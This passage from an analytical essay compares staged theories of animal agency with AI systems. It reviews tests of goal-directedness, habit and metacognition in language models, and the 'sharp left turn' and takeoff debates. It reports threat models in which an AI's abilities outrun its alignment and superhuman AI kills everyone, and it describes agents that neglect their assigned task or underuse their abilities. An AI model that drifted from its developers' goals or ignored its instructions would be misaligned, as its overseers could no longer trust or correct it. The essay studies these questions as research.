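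Mugan and MacIver count jumping spiders among the invertebrates with the best evidence of planning. If the spiders can plan but can't learn from the results of their actions, they have reached the third floor of Dennett's tower without passing through the second. It seems more likely that they can learn and nobody has found the right test for it.

### Why the staged schemes disagree

The table compares the main staged schemes. Dennett doesn't assign insects and mammals to particular floors here, so his entries are based on applying his definitions to the evidence on bees and rats.

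| Scheme | Steps | What distinguishes them | Insects | Mammals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | 4 | How candidate actions are produced and tested | Second, at least for bees | Third, if they plan |
| Ginsburg and Jablonka | 5 | How animals learn | Third, for bees and flies | Third, perhaps fourth for some; humans fifth |
| Barron and colleagues | 5 | How information flows through the nervous system | Third | Fourth; humans fifth |
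| Nejad Kourki | 3 | How cells coordinate the body | Third | Third |
| Tomasello | 4 | Layers of control over action | Not placed | Second; great apes third, humans fourth |
| Bennett | 5 | New abilities on the human line | Not placed | Third; other primates fourth, humans fifth |

Most of the disagreement arises because the schemes address different questions. A bee and a mouse can both have a brain and learn in similar ways even though their brains are wired differently, so Nejad Kourki, Ginsburg and Jablonka, and Barron and colleagues could all be right. Tomasello and Bennett leave insects out because they are tracing human ancestry, not because they think insects have no agency.

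Some disagreements are about facts, such as whether simple associative learning requires a brain, but the number of steps is also partly a matter of choice. Bennett could, for example, divide simulation into looking one step ahead and looking further, which would give him six breakthroughs instead of five.

A dividing line is less likely to be arbitrary if several different traits change at the same place, as they do when water freezes. Tomasello and Bennett both draw a line at early mammals, but their agreement is weak evidence because they use similar criteria and follow the same line of descent. Arthropods, vertebrates and cephalopods provide better evidence. Godfrey-Smith identifies these as the three groups that include species with complex, active bodies. The same three groups evolved high-resolution eyes, and they are also the groups in which Ginsburg and Jablonka expect to find unlimited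 associative learning.

This suggests that sharp sight, skilful movement and powerful learning tend to evolve together, perhaps because each makes the others more useful. But the association is loose, since many arthropods may lack some of these abilities, and the evidence for this kind of learning in cephalopods is limited. The common ancestor of the three groups was probably a simple, worm-like animal, so each group would have evolved most of these abilities separately. Even if the abilities do tend to evolve together, they could have done so slowly, with small improvements in one favouring small improvements in the others.

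## What animal tests show when applied to AI systems

Abilities that tend to evolve together in animals don't have to appear together in a machine, so an AI system needs a separate test for each part of agency. Most recent tests are on language models, which companies first train to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text and then train further, often with rewards. A language model becomes an agent when it gets tools, such as a web browser, and works through many steps, each affected by the outcome of the last. The results below concern agency unless stated otherwise, and none shows that a system has experiences.

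### Learning that lasts and learning that doesn't

In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) explain that a language model can change in two ways. Training alters its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The text it is processing, called its context, affects its replies without changing the weights. If a user teaches a model an invented rule, the model can apply the rule for the rest of that conversation, but a new conversation starts without it. Some systems save notes in a file for the model to read at the start of each session, but the weights still don't change.

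Whether a language model has anything like unlimited associative learning (UAL) depends on which kind of change counts as learning. In one conversation, a person could tell a model that a blue triangle with a bell means a prize, that an invented word means the triangle is coming, and then that the prize has become a penalty. Current models can follow instructions like these, which would seem to cover compound and novel stimuli, second-order learning and changes of value. But this requires less of the model than of an animal, because everything said earlier in the conversation is still in the model's context, while a rabbit in trace conditioning has to remember a tone that has stopped.

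Being told about a link is also different from learning it through events, even for people. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment in which some people received a shock after seeing a face, some watched another person receive one, and some were only told that a shock would follow. All three groups responded fearfully when they could see the face, but when it appeared too briefly to see consciously, only the first two groups did.

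Lasting change usually happens in separate training runs, and new training can erase what a system learned before. DQN, a program from 2015, learned to play Atari video games as well as people. But Butlin notes in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) that it lost the ability to play one game when its developers trained it on another.

In *When Will Robots Be Sentient?*, Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021) argue that a machine with unlimited associative learning (UAL) would need an architecture like the one they propose for animals, high sensitivity to its surroundings, and an ultimate value, such as keeping itself going, that gives everything it does and learns a shared context. It might also need soft materials that respond to a wide range of conditions, and a body and behaviour that develop together in stages. They are mainly interested in experience, and regard the failure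 to build a machine that can learn in any domain as a major obstacle to conscious robots.

Later systems have made part of this outdated. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate even ChatGPT-3.5, from 2022, as able to do several kinds of task that call for different abilities. Language models do this without a soft body or bodily development, which is evidence that broad ability doesn't require either. The premise is still somewhat plausible if it refers to learning new things one after another and retaining them all, because a language model's breadth comes mostly from its original training.

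*Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* accepts that engineers might build a system that had unlimited associative learning (UAL) but lacked most of the hallmarks of experience. It answers this objection in the same way as the one about viruses. The system's learning would derive from that of its living designers, so it wouldn't count against UAL as a marker of experience in its original, evolved form.

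This reply is consistent, but it means that UAL in a machine would not be evidence of experience or of agency, since agency is one of the hallmarks the machine might lack. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the 2021 argument, although Ginsburg and Jablonka co-wrote both papers. If engineers could achieve UAL without the hallmarks, it is unclear why their machine would need an ultimate value.

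### Does training by reward produce an agent?

Butlin argues that one kind of machine learning produces agents and another doesn't. He begins with the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of action, in which a bird acts when it pecks at red pellets if it has learned to do so because an internal state indicates that red pellets are there. Butlin objects that AlexNet, a program that learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, would then also count as an agent, although it doesn't seem to pursue any goal. AlexNet learned by supervised learning, in which the program receives the right answer after each picture and its own answer has no effect on what it sees next.

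In reinforcement learning, a program receives rewards instead of right answers, and its actions affect the situations it meets. To do well, it may have to choose actions that bring nothing now but make later rewards possible. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour and thinks it makes the program an agent. DQN learns in this way. After each action, it adjusts the action's stored value in proportion to

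*R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the immediate reward, *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the stored value of the action just taken, and *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the stored value of the best action in the new situation. The number *γ* makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a game offers a choice between 2 points now and a door that leads to 10 points. Suppose also that *γ* is 0.9 and each adjustment is half the amount the formula gives. The first time the program goes through the door and collects the 10 points, the value of collecting them rises from 0 to 5. The next time it opens the door, the value of opening it rises from 0 to half of 0.9 × 5, or 2.25. Because 2.25 is more than 2, the program now chooses the door over the 2 points.

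By the standards of research on rats, this is a habit, because the program would keep opening the door for a while even if the 10 points became worthless. Butlin's argument therefore supports only a minimal kind of agency, which is what he set out to define. In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that programs that search ahead using a model of their surroundings can do something more, which we can reasonably call acting for reasons.

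Training a language model to predict the next word is more like training AlexNet, because the text supplies the right answer and the model's prediction doesn't change its next input. But developers now also reward language models for the outcome of many actions in software environments. By Butlin's argument, that training could make them agents.

### Testing whether actions depend on a goal

There seems to be no published outcome-devaluation test on a trained language-model agent, but Schulz and Scheuber have designed one. They want to use it to compare theories of compulsive behaviour in people. It would work like this:

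1. Researchers train an agent briefly to earn rewards by responding to cues, and train an identical copy for much longer.
2. They make a reward worthless, either by setting it to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent.
3. They test both copies without feedback to see whether they still work for that reward.
4. If they can find a pathway in the network that links cues directly to responses, they silence it and test again.

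The copies would be better matched than any two rats. The last step, silencing a pathway, is the most informative. Language models are trained on text about habits, so they might imitate the pattern that psychologists report. But silencing a pathway changes the network without changing its input text, so imitation can't easily explain the result.

The closest existing experiments change the agent's instructions rather than the value of its reward. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took situations from the middle of simulated tasks and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The agents could still see what they had done and what was in front of them, and they could ask what the task was. The table shows how often they acted without asking.

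| Model | Household tasks | Science tasks | Shopping tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |

In the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7 per cent of its replies when there was an obvious next step, and in 28.9 per cent when there wasn't. This is weak evidence of habit, because an obvious next step is often a sensible guess. If an agent has just carried a book to a shelf, the task may well be to put it there.

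Giving the agent a different task is a better test, because continuing the old behavior is then a mistake. Liu and colleagues trained smaller models on recorded examples and tested them at intervals with new tasks for which the recorded next action was wrong. In most settings, models with more training repeated the recorded action more often. One model correctly stated that its task was to put two phones in a safe, but then put the phone it was holding into a drawer.

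This resembles the way a rat's lever-pressing can become a habit with practice. But the experimenters changed what the rats wanted, while Liu and colleagues changed what the agent was supposed to do. An agent that could predict the effects of its actions might still fail because training had taught it to neglect instructions. Better training can reduce the problem. When Liu and colleagues penalised Qwen3-8B for becoming less sensitive to the task, its average success in unfamiliar settings rose from 42.5 to 47.6 per cent.

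An agent can also achieve its goal and still be drawn to irrelevant things. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language-model agent on a grid had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It succeeded every time, but useless keys also influenced its path. The researchers suspect it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Pigeons peck at a signal for food for a similar reason, although they learn the association from their own meals.

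### How much of its ability does a model use?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, use "goal-directedness" in a different sense, to mean how fully a model uses its abilities to achieve a goal it has been given. They calculate it as

(actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − random result)

In one task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were imprecise. The researchers tested the necessary skills separately to estimate the tallest tower the model could manage. Its score was its improvement over choosing at random, divided by the improvement its skills allowed. If choosing at random gives a tower of 15 centimetres, the model's skills allow 18, and it builds one of 17, it scores 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67.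 A model that measured badly could still score 1 if it did as well as its measuring allowed.

They tested eight models in spring 2025. None was clearly fully goal-directed on the tasks that involved measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then measured each block only once. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" narrowed the gap but did not close it.

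The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, so the score seems to measure something fairly stable. But a well-practised habit could also earn a perfect score, so it doesn't measure what a devaluation test does. Low scores are also ambiguous because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, training may have taught the models to keep their answers short, much as an animal saves energy while looking for food. All eight models are now well behind the best ones, so we can learn little about current agents from their scores.

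### Knowing what one knows

The tests of metacognition are closer to their animal originals. Researchers had given monkeys and rats the option to decline a test, and *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapted this option for language models. In its Delegate Game, a model could answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate, and the goal was to get as many right answers as possible for the team. A model that can monitor its own confidence should answer the questions it would get right and give the others to its teammate.

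A model could also pass on questions that merely look hard, as a rat can learn to decline noises of middling length. Ackerman therefore controlled statistically for the length, topic and apparent difficulty of each question. For most of the models, what a model could answer still correlated with what it chose to answer, but never above about 0.3. A more sensitive measure, based on how the model divided probability among the possible answers, reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. Newer models generally did better.

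In his Second Chance Game, Ackerman showed a model a question it had already answered, told it that its answer had been wrong, and asked for a different one. The model couldn't see its old answer, so it had to work out what it would have said and avoid that. Models sometimes change their answers anyway, so Ackerman compared the results with how often they did so when told only that the first answer had been lost. Some recent models had modest success, and none of the other explanations he tested could account for the GPT models' results.

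*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested 28 models and ten people on short stories about objects in containers. In some stories, "you" leave the room while other people are still inside, so the contents of a container may change without your knowledge. The model then had to either ask a teammate what was in the container, for a half-point penalty, or pass. When the models had to choose at once, none did notably better than chance at recognising its own ignorance, although the newest did as well as people at recognising a teammate's. When they could write out their reasoning first, the best were almost perfect.

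The difference between self and others is striking, but the task tests a different ability from the one monkeys showed when they declined a memory test. A monkey that has forgotten a picture lacks the information, while the model has the whole story in front of it and must infer what a character called "you" would know. A model could do badly at that inference and still be able to judge its own confidence.

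Experiments that alter a model's internal activity test introspection more directly. In 2025 Anthropic researchers altered the activity of Claude models by adding patterns that represent particular concepts, then asked the models whether they noticed anything unusual. The models sometimes named the right concept but usually missed it. The researchers hadn't mentioned the concept in the text, so the models couldn't have found it there. These results are evidence that the models have some access to their internal states, though it is unreliable.

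### What passing and failing can show

Unlike a rat, a language model may have read about devaluation experiments. Schulz and Scheuber illustrate the problem with an earlier study in which GPT-4 answered an anxiety questionnaire. Its anxiety score rose after it read about a traumatic event, then fell after it read a relaxation exercise. Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other companies how a person who had read those texts would score. The models correctly predicted the direction and size of both changes. GPT-4 could therefore have produced its answers by continuing the text in a plausible way, without any state resembling anxiety.

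The experiment couldn't show whether GPT-4 had such a state, since a model might give the same answers with or without one. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies that used psychiatric terms for machines or induced comparable states in them. None of those on machines trained on text had tested and ruled out this explanation. For states that come from training, they suggest giving an untrained copy a written account of the training. If the copy then behaves in the same way, reading about the experience was enough to produce the behavior.

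Unfamiliar tests help, and Ackerman designed his games partly for that reason. But even a new test can sometimes be solved with a shortcut. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out that models can improve at judging their own reliability by using rules of thumb, without access to their internal states.

Failure can be misleading too. Some of the models in Ackerman's Delegate Game rarely handed a question to their teammate, even when the teammate had answered everything correctly, perhaps because training had made them reluctant to defer. An animal may fail the mirror test because it doesn't care about the mark. Garrett, Allan and Daw argue in *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice* that an agent that plans with a model of its surroundings can fail a devaluation test, so failing one wouldn't prove that the agent acts from habit. As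 the stories about containers show, the same AI model can fail a test when it has to answer at once and pass when it has room to reason.

### Two ways to map AI agency

*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) places animals and machines on a map with three scales: computational complexity, interaction with other agents, and agency. Its co-authors include Michael Levin, who proposed the continuum from clocks to people. On this map, animals are spread widely along the agency scale, while AI systems cluster at high computation and low agency. A large gap separates them from the animals with more agency.

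The gap depends on how they define agency, which is how much a system's choices matter for its own survival. They write this as

*A* = |∂*J*/∂*π*|

Here *π* is the system's way of choosing actions, and *J* is its expected distance from death or breakdown over a period of time. Agency is high if a change in *π* greatly changes *J*. A bacterium that stops responding to food may starve, but a chess program that starts playing badly keeps running. Solé and colleagues add that people set AI systems' objectives and can copy, pause and restart them.

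This still describes most AI agents in late 2026. An agent may complete a software project that would take a skilled person a day or more, but it will go on existing whether or not the software works. By this definition, its agency has hardly increased. This seems a reason to doubt the definition as a general measure, because the agent has chosen a long series of actions in pursuit of a goal. The definition also implies that a patient whose survival depends entirely on the hospital staff has almost no agency, even if she is carefully planning her daughter's wedding. An AI agent would also gain agency if its owner decided to switch it off after its next mistake, even if it still chose its actions in the same way.

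The map is more useful as a reminder that AI systems lack something basic to animals, the need to act in order to survive. Solé and colleagues, like Bronfman and colleagues, give self-preservation a central place, yet language models have become very capable without that need.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AI systems from 0 to 5 on four scales. Autonomy is how far a system can act without human direction, and efficacy is how much it can affect its surroundings. Goal complexity depends on how many subgoals it can balance and put in order, and generality depends on how many kinds of task it can do.

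| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

This fits late-2026 agents better, because it can reflect that they work for longer and with less supervision than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. A level 4 system can do everything by itself in certain circumstances, which now fairly describes how some agents work on software. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel developed the scales to help people govern AI, and the ratings don't show how a system controls its actions. A car that planned its route could get the same ratings as one that had learned the same route by habit.

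The ratings also depend partly on what people connect a system to. Efficacy is higher in the physical world than in a simulation, so the same model can move up the scale when it gains control of a robot. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect that adding tools, memory or reasoning can change a system's profile sharply. For example, a developer can give a model a web browser in an afternoon, which lets the system do new things without any change to its weights.

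## What evolution suggests about agency arising in training

Agency in AI might build up slowly during training, or developers might add much of it quickly, as they can add a web browser in an afternoon. Evolution is the only process known to have produced agents from scratch, so people look to it for guidance, but they reach opposite conclusions. Some argue that agency built up gradually in animals, so it will build up gradually in AI. Others argue that human abilities advanced very quickly compared with those of other animals, so AI abilities may too.

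Each inference combines a claim about evolution with a claim that training resembles evolution in the relevant way. The inference that agency will arise gradually in training is weaker than it looks on both counts. The animal evidence only slightly favours gradual change. Complex traits also evolve gradually largely because natural selection works on small inherited changes and can't plan ahead, whereas a company building a product can plan ahead and make large changes. People who worry about AI have given more attention to the inference that agency will arise in steps, because it implies that they might get little warning.

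### The sharp left turn

The best-known version comes from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*. It is partly about abilities and partly about alignment, which here means that an AI pursues what its developers intended:

1. At some point an AI begins to do well in fields far from its training. Humans did this when they reached the Moon, although natural selection had never favoured good rocket engineers.
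2. The change is likely because accurate, useful thinking follows the same principles in every field, so many different kinds of training push a system towards it.
3. Nothing comparable pulls the system's goals towards the ones its developers wanted.
4. Its abilities therefore improve rapidly while its alignment breaks down. Natural selection gave our ancestors appetites that led them to reproduce, but people with those appetites went on to invent contraception.

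Soares calls this combined change a "sharp left turn". As evidence that it can happen quickly, he points out that humans travel far faster and higher than other animals and carry far more. But these achievements depend on machines and the societies that build them. A person living 100,000 years ago had much the same brain as people today and could not fly. Soares anticipates the reply that culture made the difference but chooses not to argue the point.

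Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky restated the argument about speed in 2025 in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that our ancestors' brains grew gradually. A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts. They propose that this growth crossed a threshold, as a nuclear reaction does.

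A small change in a cause can produce a very large change in its effect. In a nuclear chain reaction, each atom that splits releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If we start with 1,000 neutrons and each produces 0.99 new ones on average, practically none are left after 1,000 rounds, but if each produces 1.01, there are about 21 million.

This version is compatible with the animal evidence for gradual change, which makes it more plausible than the original but harder to test. Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody knows where the thresholds are for AI. Language and science may not be thresholds, since AI systems had some knowledge of both from the start, but better long-term memory might be one. Years of smooth progress would then be a poor guide to what comes next. Their wider claim, that superhuman AI would kill everyone, doesn't depend on a fast change.

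### Did culture cause the human take-off?

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that the human take-off had a cause that AI training doesn't share. In most animals, he says, whatever an individual learns dies with it, but human culture preserves some of what people learn. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments over a 20-year generation, while natural selection adjusts the species' genes once. Even if culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what brains learn, it accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do.

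On this account, brains improved steadily, but this made little difference until people could build on what earlier generations had learned. AI developers have no similar waste to eliminate. They put most of their computing power into one large training run, rather than throwing away billions of steps of learning to make each small change to the design, and the text they train on already contains what people have learned.

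Pope allows that a fast change could happen in two ways. AI systems could speed up AI research, or they could collect their own training data much faster than human scientists do. He expects either to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture.

Pope also rejects the comparison between contraception and misaligned AI. People born today grow up and learn in the modern world, rather than training in prehistoric Africa and then moving to a city, so he regards ancient and modern people as separate training runs. That is a good reason not to treat contraception as an example of a trained system going wrong in new surroundings. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, replies by imagining a designer who built humans 100,000 years ago and gave them a taste for sweet food and an urge to explore. She would hardly have predicted ice cream and video games. Developers who choose an AI's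 rewards may be in a similar position if the AI can later change its surroundings.

### How much Pope's reply leaves standing

Jan Kulveit's *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (2023) argues that Pope's history is speculative. Many animals pass things on without genes, by teaching, imitating, transmitting hormones before birth and leaving behind structures such as beaver dams. If this is so useful and so common, it would be surprising if a huge gain from it had remained untapped until humans. Kulveit suggests that the crucial event was culture beginning to evolve by itself, once each idea spread to more than one new person on average. The nuclear reaction has the same kind of threshold.

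A reader replied that a hormone or a dam can't carry general knowledge about the world as language can. That seems right, so Pope's explanation still holds in broad terms. Another reader gave dates that also support it. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 6,000. Kulveit is still right that nobody knows exactly what started the process, and we would need to know that to conclude, as Pope does, that evolution is irrelevant to forecasts about AI.

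Byrnes objects that passing on ideas isn't enough, because people also have to pick out the good ones and keep building on them. When he wrote, language models could share ideas but didn't permanently correct what they knew, and he expected a large change once they could do all of this. He thought the change would probably take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

Byrnes was mainly concerned with judging ideas that programs can't check the way they can check mathematical proofs. Models still have trouble with such ideas. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new tests for AI systems, staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, considered none of the tests useful.

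Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that explaining one event in human history doesn't make evolution irrelevant. Pope answers that the human take-off is evidence of a general tendency only if it would have been unlikely without that tendency.

Suppose we begin with even odds that learning systems in general tend to take off, and that such a tendency would make the human take-off 95 per cent likely. The conclusion then depends on how likely the take-off would have been without the tendency:

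| Chance of the human take-off without a general tendency | Chance that the tendency exists, given the take-off |
|---|---|
| 1% (culture explains little) | 99% |
| 90% (culture explains nearly everything) | 51% |
| 45.5% (even odds on the two rows above) | 68% |

Pope's position is close to the middle row. Someone who takes Kulveit's doubts seriously should be nearer the last row, where the human case is some evidence of a general tendency but far from proof.

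### Genomes and networks

Comparing AI with evolution also requires identifying what in AI corresponds to what in biology. Natural selection changes a genome, which builds a brain, which then learns. Gradient descent, the method used to train language models, adjusts the network itself. After each batch of text, it calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's errors, then changes all the weights to reduce them.

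A large language model can store far more information than a genome. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares put the human genome at about 750 megabytes. The weights of the 2024 language model Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, roughly a thousand times as much. A genome therefore has to rely on compact solutions, such as a general ability to learn, while a network can also store many separate patterns. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that the models of 2024 consisted largely of such patterns, though they were less sure about those of 2025. If they are right, a network could acquire the behaviour of an agent one situation at a time, without a unified mechanism for pursuing goals.

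Byrnes prefers to compare the genome to the code that sets up training, and an animal's lifetime learning to the training itself. On that view, the rats whose lever-pressing became a habit are a better guide to a training run than the Cambrian explosion. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training to breeding instead, since breeders choose animals for a trait they want. Neither comparison gives us a reason to expect training to follow the pace of natural evolution.

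A training run also has no obvious counterpart to evolvability. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (Erden, 2025) describes gradient descent as selection from the random patterns in a new network. Evolution keeps producing fresh variation on top of what it has built, whereas new training can erase what a network has learned, as it did with DQN.

Evolvability makes more sense as a property of the designs that developers copy and modify. The transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, dates from 2017. Yudkowsky and Soares note that it was only a modest improvement on its competitors on some graphs, yet it made AI far more useful. This resembles Barron and colleagues' account of brains, in which a new architecture spreads because it is more efficient and the new abilities come later. The transformer, which came from a design decision, is the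 closest thing in AI to what they call a major transition.

### A different clock and a different order

Even if training builds agency gradually, people may experience it as sudden. Our ancestors took millions of years to evolve brains three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's. According to an unofficial estimate that Yudkowsky and Soares cite, OpenAI's models grew about a thousandfold in four years, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. An ability that develops smoothly over a six-week training run will seem to appear all at once to anyone who sees only the finished model.

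Continuous change can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but too steep to ski safely. The post describes a forecast by Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do a fifth of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. Progress in this forecast is continuous, but governments would have little time to respond.

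Language models also gain abilities in a different order from animals. Animals could coordinate their bodies, learn from results and act for goals long before any could speak. Language models learn language first, and developers then train them to act. In Dennett's terms, they start with the Gregorian creature's tools and learn by trial and error afterwards. So when a model has one ability, we can't infer that it also has the abilities that came earlier in animals. For example, a child who can explain a plan can also remember yesterday, but a language model may be able to explain a plan without being able to remember yesterday.

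Developers can also finish building an ability before adding it to a model. Evolution can't work this way, because a new trait in an animal has to bring some benefit almost at once. A company can pay for years of work on memory before it helps any customer, then connect the finished memory to a capable model. This is one of the better reasons to expect some abrupt changes in AI, and it comes from engineering and doesn't depend on the human take-off.

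### What separate origins would tell us

Some parts of agency, such as instrumental learning and skilled movement, seem to have evolved more than once. If training resembled evolution closely enough, this would suggest that systems with different designs tend to acquire agency whenever their training rewards them for acting over time in a changing world. It would also give some support to Soares's claim that many kinds of training lead to the same general skills.

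We can use separate origins to judge how likely a result is, but not how fast it comes, since three lineages could each take 50 million years to evolve the same ability. We can also learn little from separate origins about the human take-off, because only one lineage has produced technology like ours. If several AI companies built similar agents, that would be much weaker evidence than the animal cases, because the companies use similar networks, train them on much of the same text and copy one another's methods.

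### Sudden change during training

Training is better evidence than any analogy, and some skills appear in it quite suddenly. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict whatever followed it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" once, an induction head helps the model predict "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs". Induction heads formed within a short period early in training, and the models became much better at using earlier text at the same time. This is a real change inside a network, but the simple skill it produces is far short of agency.

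Other jumps come from how researchers score models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many abilities that seem to appear suddenly in language models improve smoothly if researchers give partial credit. The table shows why, using a task in which the model must get all 20 steps right.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 1% |
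| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

On a task with 20 steps, improving an agent's success rate on each step from 50 to 80 per cent makes almost no visible difference, while improving it from 90 to 99 per cent looks like a breakthrough. But an agent often has to complete the whole task to be useful. Someone who asks it to book a flight gets no use from the first 19 steps if it fails at payment. The jump is misleading about what changed inside the model, but it accurately reflects what people can use the model for.

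Chance also affects whether a model learns a skill. In 2025 Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained the same small models many times, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the network's starting weights. On some tasks the runs divided into those that learned the skill and those that didn't, and the share that learned it rose gradually with model size. Researchers who trained only one model of each size could easily see a sudden jump in ability, even though the odds of learning the skill had risen smoothly. Similarly, the average for the *Stentor* cells changed smoothly even though individual cells changed abruptly.

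These studies concern particular skills. Training by reward is more relevant to agency, because it is the kind of training that Butlin thinks can produce agents. Companies did much more of it in 2025, and Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, observed that progress sped up somewhat but without very large jumps.

### One leap and two smoother trends

Benchmarks show the same mixture. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI in unfamiliar game-like environments where it has to work out what to do. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the environments, but the leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent. Astra reached 100 per cent with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so nearly 30 points depended on how the testers connected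 the model to the game.

METR's measure has changed much more smoothly. METR records how long skilled people take to do various tasks, mostly in software, and defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time. The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year. Greenblatt had estimated doubling times of about 210 days over the longer term, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, so the trend has been speeding up.

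Whether this looks explosive depends on the units. Suppose an agent has a constant chance of failing for each hour of work that a task would take a person. With a one-hour horizon, it gets through 50 per cent of those hours without failing, and with a 27-hour horizon, about 97.5 per cent. The horizon has grown 27-fold and can keep growing, while the hourly success rate has less than 3 percentage points left to gain. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. If that is right, we can't tell from the shape of a curve whether the underlying ability increased in a step.

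The time horizons are also uncertain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives one model's horizon as about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis treats human completion times, the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent.

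The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. Claude Fable 5.2 then raised the record from 169 to 174 in November, which was ahead of the earlier trend but a far smaller jump than the one on ARC-AGI-3. Combining benchmarks can hide jumps, however, because the overall score can rise smoothly even if each benchmark jumps at a different time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress on several measures sped up around 2024, when companies began releasing models trained to reason at length, but warns that progress may have been slower on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

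One of Pope's two routes to a fast change may now be under way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. A doubling is far smaller than the 100,000-fold change that Pope attributes to culture, but a process that builds on its own results can keep accelerating. We can't use evolution to predict how far this one will go, because no animal has ever redesigned its own brain.

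### Greater capability without greater agency

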